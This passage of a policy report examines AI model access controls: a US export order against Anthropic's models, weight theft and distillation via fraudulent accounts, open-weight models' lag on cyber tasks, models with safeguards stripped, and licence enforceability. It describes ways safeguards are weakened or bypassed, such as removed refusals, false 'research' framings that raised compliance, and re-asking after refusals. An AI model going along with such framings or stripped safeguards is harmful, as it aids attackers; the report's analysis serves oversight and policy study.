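Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The model with fewer safeguards came back first, but only for a short list of organisations that officials could check individually. They had no such check on Fable's users.

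Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

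Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The gain in security was probably small, because less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Fable's service passes requests blocked by the new classifier to Opus 4.8. All the models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models and the task, whereas the order contained no technical evidence.

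### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The order relied on a legal claim that Commerce had never made before, that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once, without public consultation. It had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

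Lawyers mostly agree that the weights could count as technology, because anyone who has them has the model. But a customer sends a question and gets an answer, without ever receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a release of the model stretches the rules considerably. BIS said in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on BIS's website when the letter went out.

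The government could respond in two ways. One is to argue that a foreign company can train its own model on a hosted model's outputs, so access does give away some of the technology. The Harvard essay compares these outputs to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the regulations expressly exclude object code but have no equivalent rule for a model's outputs.

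Rozenshtein suggests the other answer, that an individual output could be controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. This theory makes sense for dangerous outputs but gives much less support to a ban on every output, including what Fable might tell a Canadian lawyer about a contract. He thinks the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous outputs from the rest, which the two sides disagreed about.

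The order was also much broader than the regulation it cited. That regulation deals with military intelligence in listed countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence worldwide.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS control remote access to items already subject to export rules. This suggests that BIS lacks that power now, since the bill would otherwise be largely unnecessary. The evidence isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has, but BIS's own opinions support the same conclusion.

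Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate reason for a court to rule on them.

In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access that regulates chips, which physically cross borders, so BIS does not need to classify the rental of computing time as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also formally removed model weights from the list of controlled items, to which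 the Biden administration had added them in January 2025. It does not address whether asking a model a question can be an export.

### What the shutdown meant for customers

The June order worked faster and more widely than any other control on a foundation model has. A public model became unavailable in every country on the evening its developer received a letter. That speed would have been valuable if Fable had really given criminals a new weapon.

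The same speed is dangerous when officials don't have to explain themselves. Commerce hadn't published any standard that Fable had failed, and it didn't give Anthropic a hearing before the order took effect. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These facts raise the suspicion that the order was a punishment but don't prove it, and a published procedure would have made that suspicion easier to test.

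Anthropic's statement said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a July bill of that general kind, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. Under such a law, companies would at least know what could trigger an order, which they don't under the voluntary federal review of new models.

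Some European lawmakers responded to the order by calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and saying that the EU needed AI of its own. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The company advertised that customers anywhere could download the model and run it on their own hardware. On 14 June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to consider open weights so that they would control their own systems.

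Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but Z.AI must have trained GLM-5.2 before 12 June and might have released it that week anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser also give no figures for customers who switched because of the shutdown. Their argument is more convincing as a prediction, because a hospital or bank that builds its work around a hosted model now has to plan for losing it overnight. A downloaded model removes that risk, but the customer has to find and install any later fixes itself.

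### Theft of the weights

All of these controls depend on nobody else having the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer can probably stop.

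| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or malicious insider | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
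| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

The main recommendations are to keep copies of the model in as few places as possible, reduce the number of people who can reach them, and restrict the programs those people use. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was impossible to reach with existing technology and that developers would need government help to get there.

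One useful defence exploits the size of the files. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. If a developer limits the data that can leave its secure network to one megabyte per second, copying the whole model takes:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

A security team has a reasonable chance of noticing such a long transfer. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security measures with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including limits of this kind and a requirement that two people approve certain sensitive actions. It said the measures were meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated ones. Google DeepMind's safety framework ties its recommended protections to RAND's levels. Developers reveal few details of their security, partly for good reason,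 so outsiders can seldom tell which level a company has reached.

Commercial success makes theft of a model's weights harder to prevent. Anthropic offers Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own platform. Every additional site that stores the weights needs the same protection, because a thief has to get into only one.

### Distillation

Instead of stealing the weights, a competitor can distil a hosted model by training its own model on the hosted model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

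In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that people linked to DeepSeek had evaded its restrictions by routing requests through intermediaries that hid their source. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had gone through resellers. It identified them from IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies.

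Anthropic's figures show why rate limits are a weak defence:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could easily reach 670 exchanges. Even with a strict limit of 100 exchanges a day per account, the same accounts could have collected all 16 million in about a week. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts instead, such as large numbers of similar requests about the same few abilities. Some of the requests it attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, and such reasoning is especially useful for training.

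DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained on those models' answers, but that web pages in its training data contained many of them, so its model could have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible because such text is common online, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts. Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because it had also trained on other people's work and had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That is a fair point about who deserves sympathy, but it doesn't help establish whether the accounts existed.

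It is harder to tell how much the Chinese companies gained. DeepSeek's own work suggests that 150,000 exchanges could be enough to matter, though some critics thought they were too few. The company used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1, to give much smaller models strong reasoning abilities. A collection about a fifth of that size could help with a particular skill, and the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax could help with many. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how many a company used in training, or how good its model would have been without them.

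Providers can slow distillation by checking identities more strictly, closing suspicious accounts and showing users only a summary of a model's reasoning. They can't stop it entirely, because answers that are useful to customers are also useful as training data. A company that distils a hosted model copies its abilities but not the filters and monitoring around it. If the company then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can use the copied abilities without sending requests to the original provider.

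## What is lost when weights are published, and how much harm follows?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that each download of an open-weight model ends the developer's control over that copy. Publication ends four things everywhere except on the developer's own hosted service.

| What ends | What the developer can still do | How far that helps |
|---|---|---|
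| Recall | Stop distributing the files | New users find the model less easily. Existing copies still work, and their owners can pass them on. |
| Compulsory updates | Publish a corrected version | People who want the correction install it. Someone who benefits from the fault keeps the old version. |
| Central monitoring | Watch its own hosted service | The developer learns nothing about use on other people's machines. |
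| Filters outside the weights | Publish a filter along with the model | Careful companies install it. Anyone else can leave it out. |

Stopping distribution of a model helps most in the first hours, before many people have it. People downloaded gpt-oss roughly 100,000 times a day, and at that rate even a developer that noticed a serious fault within a day could be too late.

Releasing a better model gradually takes a flawed one out of use, because most people switch to newer, more useful models on their own. But this does little about deliberate misuse, since a criminal can keep the old model or remove the safeguards from the new one, which is probably more capable.

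Publishing the weights also limits the value of the developer's safety tests. Toh and Jain note that people can modify a model that passed its tests into versions that would have failed them, and nobody has to test those versions before use.

### How long does it take open models to catch up?

When a dangerous ability first appears in a hosted model, the provider can filter and monitor its use. Those controls lose much of their value once someone publishes an open-weight model that has the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the time in between as a chance for defenders to prepare.

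In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models with an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each open model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

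The research group Epoch AI used its own index of general ability to average the gap over the leading open models released between January and May 2026. It also has a version of the index for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on that version, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

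AISI ran two kinds of cybersecurity test in July. On a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

| Measurement | Subject | Best open model | Gap |
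|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of several | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because the researchers used different end dates. Raschka's 93 days and Epoch's six to seven months run up to the day of measurement, while AISI's figure ends at the open model's release. The leading open model also changed between July and December.

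How far an open model trails depends more on the subject being tested. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But in a joint cybersecurity test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

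Even within cybersecurity, the ranking of models can reverse depending on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both at writing working attacks.

Open models also lag less on public tests, which anyone can study in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

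In cybersecurity, a reasonable estimate is that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. AISI found a gap of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The gap had narrowed by July 2026 and has stayed about the same since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks. In June, the US government had considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to bar foreigners from using it. Less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well on these tests.

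Downloading such a model is easier than running it, because the largest ones need many expensive chips. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. During that year or so, many people who want a large model's abilities have to rent machines from a company that could still refuse them.

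### How many models without safeguards are in circulation?

Three studies have counted models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed or weakened.

| Study | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, August 2025 | Examined more than 700,000 language models | 11,598 models |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, September 2025 | Searched names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest missing safeguards | 8,608 repositories |
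| *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, September 2026 | Searched in several languages and went through the uploads of 15 prolific producers, then had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates | 12,360 repositories |

These numbers don't form a trend. The two 2025 studies appeared a month apart, but their counts differ by 3,000, so method affects the count at least as much as time does. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) included "roleplay" among its search words, so it probably counted some models made for fiction.

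A repository is a folder of files on the hub, and many repositories can hold the same model. Of the 12,360 repositories in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), only 3,471 held an original modified model. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware and remain available if the uploader of the original deletes it. The rest held either blends of several models or datasets for malicious training. The study also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend these modified models.

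The best evidence of growth comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used a single method to count how many of these models appeared each month. The count rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. Far fewer people were involved, because Hugging Face counts another download whenever someone sets up the same model on a new machine. Download counts also don't show why people want a model, since a fraudster and a novelist tired of refusals may download the same file.

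The modifications make models much more likely to comply with unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested a selection of models with such requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The original models complied with 18.8% of the requests, and the modified ones with 74.1% on average. Size made little difference, as some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

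### Synthetic images of child abuse

The clearest evidence that open weights have caused harm concerns sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making these images. They cite other researchers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed.

Open weights almost certainly made a difference here. An image model can produce new images, including of a real child whose photograph the offender has, whereas a search engine can only find existing ones. People can abuse hosted image generators too, but the provider can block requests, close the account and give the police its records. An offender who runs a modified model at home avoids all of that. Image models are also much smaller than leading language models, so an ordinary computer can run them.

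The finding does not show how large the effect is, because some offenders would have used other software. But a safeguard that stopped only some of them would have spared some children.

### Cybercrime

The evidence on cybercrime is harder to interpret because the best-documented attacks involved hosted models. In late 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its hosted model, Claude. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was an OpenAI model whose weights were not public.

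These cases prove that attackers don't need open weights, but they are weak evidence of how often attackers use them. Anthropic could discover the campaign because it monitors its users. Nobody is in a position to discover the same thing on a private computer, so the public record will always undercount cases involving open models.

A possible exception came in August 2026, when Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent consists of a model and the software that operates it, and open-source software can also run a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that the attack involved open weights.

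Controlled tests show more clearly what open models could contribute. Epoch AI studied the delay between a software maker publishing the code for a security fix and users receiving the update. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI's testers met little resistance from recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again.

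Criminals may not yet need AI that can exploit unknown flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees good evidence that they use AI for phishing messages, copying websites and parts of some attacks, but not that they commonly use it to exploit unknown flaws. Attacks on years-old flaws still work because many organisations never install the fixes. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out an entire attack.

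Open weights probably add little to phishing, because a request for a polite email from a bank looks innocent and a hosted model will usually write it. They should matter more for writing attack code, which hosted providers try hard to block. The gap in cybersecurity is therefore more important than the general gap, and it is also larger.

### Terrorism

Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, published a pilot test in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US military academy at West Point. His team asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each exchange was a single request and answer, with no attempt to trick the model.

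About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The team set this baseline by running equivalent searches automatically and collecting what a competent person could have found in a similar time. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the baseline.

Hadley found no clear division between open and closed models. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest. Models of both kinds were easy to mislead, and compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to doing research. The exceptions were two open models whose safeguards had been removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

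A would-be terrorist can often get help from an ordinary model just by lying about the reason. A modified open model is more reliable, and it offers secrecy because there are no accounts or logs and no provider who might notice. Hadley considers such a model close to an ideal technology for terrorists, who have historically preferred cheap, simple, adaptable tools.

The record of real attacks is less conclusive. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count can't show how many attackers would have failed without a model, or would have managed with a search engine. Other researchers argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and Hadley largely accepts their reasoning. If they are right, secrecy could still matter a great deal, because police often catch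 plotters through the traces they leave with companies.

### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, the only evidence comes from tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, and refused none of the risky ones. This suggests that open weights do add to the risk, because they offer knowledge close to that of the best hosted models without the filters that companies place around it.

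A model can answer questions correctly and still be a poor guide to growing a virus, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Comparisons with a search engine also measure the quality of answers, and a better one doesn't always lead to a successful experiment.

The absence of an attack so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that open models doubled the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of seeing no attack in three years would be:

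without open models: 0.99³ ≈ 97%

with open models: 0.98³ ≈ 94%

Three quiet years are almost equally likely in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in, even though the second involves twice the risk. Kapoor and colleagues' marginal risk test has the same problem here. It requires estimating a difference that nobody can observe directly, and anyone who applies it to biology has to rely on expert judgement about what test results mean.

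### What research gains

Open weights let researchers study a model without its developer's permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Some of the work of AISI's model transparency team also requires the weights. TamperBench, the comparison of defences against tampering, depended on 21 open-weight models. Much of the evidence about how easily safeguards fail therefore exists because developers published weights.

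Developers could instead give selected researchers access to a closed model. That would allow some of the same work, but the developer would choose the researchers and could end their access. Researchers can study many questions about how models behave without the newest model. Research is therefore a strong reason to publish capable models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable model as soon as it is finished.

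### Privacy, cost and competition

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. This benefit follows directly from how the model runs, but it applies only to organisations that own or control the machines. A customer who rents an open model from an inference provider still has to trust that provider with their data.

AISI compared costs using developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These were cybersecurity tasks, so attackers can also make these savings.

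An open model isn't always cheaper than a closed one. Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). According to the newsletter Interconnects, prices fall sharply once an open model can do a job, while the best closed models keep earning money from harder jobs that only they can do. It counts four substantial providers of closed models and many more developers of open ones, though most users of open models choose among a few.

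Companies can also build competing products without training a model from scratch, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Toh and Jain add that people can adapt open models to languages and specialised fields that large providers neglect.

### National independence

Nobody can recall a harmful model once its weights are published, but the same permanence protects people who depend on a useful one. AISI counts it as a benefit that a provider can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once it is in use. An order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June could not have switched off a model already running on customers' own machines.

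This independence is limited because a country still needs chips and someone to keep publishing good models. At present, most of those publishers are Chinese. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that distrusts both American hosting and Chinese developers has to accept a less capable model or pay to train its own.

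### Defensive security

Security teams do much of the same work as attackers, including searching software for flaws and testing whether an attack would succeed. Filters on hosted models often block this work, and Anthropic's filters blocked even ordinary programming work after the company tightened them in June. An open model rarely refuses, and a bank can use one to examine its own code without sharing it with another company.

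It isn't clear that defenders gain more than attackers. Defenders have an advantage when they search their own software before release, because outsiders can't yet see the code, but they are at a disadvantage once the software is in use, because an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to get a fix to every user. Epoch's Firefox experiment concerned this later period. Software makers can respond by delivering updates sooner after publishing a fix, which would help against attackers whatever model they use.

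## Do licences and usage policies bind people who download a model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still attach terms to them. Three documents may accompany the files. A model card describes the model, including its purpose, training, test results and known faults. An acceptable use policy lists the uses the developer forbids, such as fraud or weapons design. A licence grants legal permission to copy, change and pass on the model, sometimes with conditions. Developers can use a model card to warn people about a danger but not to forbid anything, and a usage policy usually has legal force only if the licence includes it.

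### What the licences allow

Many developers of open-weight models use a licence written for ordinary software. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell a model for any purpose, as long as they keep the legal notices. Responsible AI licences grant similar freedom but forbid a list of harmful uses, and anyone who shares the model or a modified version must apply the same limits. Some developers write custom licences with commercial conditions, as Meta did for Llama.

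McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 61.5% had an open-source licence and 12.1% had one that restricted how people could use the model.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Conditions for sharing or selling | Derived models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the legal notices | Any terms, though Apache requires a note of changes |
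| OpenRAIL-M, used for Stable Diffusion | A list that includes harassment and medical advice | Pass on the restrictions | The same restrictions |
| Llama community licence | Those in Meta's usage policy | Separate permission for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Since Llama 3.1, names must begin with "Llama" |
| Kimi K3 licence | None listed, but use must be lawful | Large companies that host the model need an agreement with Moonshot | The same commercial conditions |
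| MiniMax M2.7 licence | A list that includes any military purpose | Written permission for commercial use | The same conditions |

Chinese developers chose very different terms for their 2026 models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the plain MIT licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 includes detailed commercial terms, but its only rule on misuse is that people obey the law. A company that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. The licence for MiniMax M2.7, reproduced in AboutCode's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, restricts both commercial use and misuse.

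Google has moved towards fewer restrictions. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* made a prohibited-use policy part of the agreement for earlier Gemma models, but *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the newer models would use the Apache 2.0 licence.

Custom licence terms can confuse even people who want to follow them. On MiniMax's Hugging Face page, someone asked whether they needed permission to write a commercial application with a downloaded copy of M2.7. Another user argued that the licence could make it illegal to contribute a bug fix to Linux, because companies use Linux commercially. A MiniMax employee replied that personal use was free with "no strings attached". However, the licence's list of forbidden uses applies to everyone.

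### What accompanies the 500 most popular models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It recorded which documents each model had and searched the model cards for words related to safety.

| What they found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
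| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence of any kind | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| A permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for usage policies depends heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would raise the figure to 40.4%. Leaving it out makes sense for judging whether the policy binds anyone, because people who download Qwen may never learn that it exists.

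The cards probably contain less safety information than the word search suggests. The search terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers included any word beginning with "capabilit", so the 256 cards counted as touching on the subject could include some that contained only praise for a model's capabilities.

How often a model card used safety terms was almost unrelated to how many people downloaded the model, so popularity evidently doesn't lead developers to document their models better. The use of these terms depended more on the developer, with Meta and Google using more of them than Alibaba.

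### Why the terms are hard to enforce

An ordinary software licence works because the author owns the copyright in the code. Other people need permission to copy it, so the author can attach conditions to that permission. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that developers have similar rights over weights, which a court might consider purely functional. Copyright also requires a human author, as Chae and colleagues note, but a training algorithm sets the weights. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the licence loses its main legal basis.

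No court has settled this question, according to Chae and colleagues. The Decoder reports that courts in Munich and London disagreed about whether weights can be an illegal copy of the works a model was trained on. That is a separate question, because a model could contain copies of other people's songs even if its developer had no copyright in the weights.

A developer could rely on contract law instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "I accept" before downloading a model has probably agreed, but someone who uses a plain download link may not have if the policy is on another website. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts are generally sceptical of linked terms that a user had no reason to notice. A person who gets the files from another uploader may never have dealt with the developer. Even if a contract is valid, some US courts won't enforce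 a term that forbids copying something copyright law doesn't protect.

Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen has a further problem because the company publishes most of the models under Apache 2.0, which gives everyone a broad right to use them for any purpose. A user accused of breaking the policy could reply that the licence allowed what they did, and Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail.

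Developers also have to find out about a violation before they can act on it. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for this as severely lacking. Existing scanners can detect that a program uses a particular model, but they are much worse at showing what people do with it. Hidden marks in a model's weights or outputs might eventually help trace harmful content back to the model, but someone would still have to identify whoever made the content.

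### Has a developer enforced its terms?

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms. Some had suspended accounts, which works only on a hosted service. Stable Diffusion was an obvious test case, because its licence forbids harassment and many people had used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco city attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it didn't depend on whether the models' licences were valid.

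In 2024, Reuters found that researchers linked to China's military had used Meta's Llama to build a tool called ChatBIT. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had limited ways to enforce that policy because its models were public (Reuters, carried by Daily Maverick, 2024).

A dispute between companies is easier to resolve, as Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 suggests. According to Willison (2026), Kimi's licences since July 2025 have added a clause to the MIT licence that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Dataconomy reports that a Cursor co-founder called leaving Kimi out of the launch announcement "a miss", while Lee Robinson, also at Cursor, said the company was following the licence. Cursor had got the model through Fireworks, an authorised Moonshot partner, and Moonshot congratulated Cursor on the launch. Moonshot's K3 licence now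 exempts anyone who uses the model through a certified partner from displaying its name.

### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose a developer publishes a base model under a responsible AI licence that forbids medical decision-making. A company fine-tunes it and includes the ban in its own licence, as required. A hobbyist then merges the fine-tuned model with another by combining their weights, and labels the result "MIT". An application maker sees the label and uses the merged model in a tool that recommends treatments.

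The ban is no longer visible after the merge. The hobbyist may have broken the licence, but the application maker never agreed to it. To stop the application maker, the original developer would probably have to rely on copyright, which applies even to people who haven't agreed to a licence. Doubt about whether copyright covers weights therefore matters most for users far down the chain, whom the developer is also least likely to know about.

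Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, measured how often licence labels disappear. They traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. When a model had a licence written specifically for AI, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, the application had the same type of licence only 4.2% of the time. Most of the others had a permissive label. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped StarCoder's.

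These figures probably overstate how many restrictions lose their legal effect. An application's licence label may cover only its own code, while the model it downloads remains under the original terms. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels, not legal status. Their results are better evidence that people who check only an application's licence will rarely learn about limits on the model inside it. The study also covered only models that declare their training data and didn't measure what happens when someone fine-tunes or merges a model, so it doesn't show how common the hypothetical hobbyist's mistake is.

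### What licences still achieve

Licences are most effective against large companies, which have money to lose and lawyers who warn them of the risk. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, treats open-weight models as raising different legal questions from those raised by hosted services and ordinary open-source software. A large company is unlikely to risk an important product on the untested theory that a model's licence is unenforceable, even if the theory is sound.

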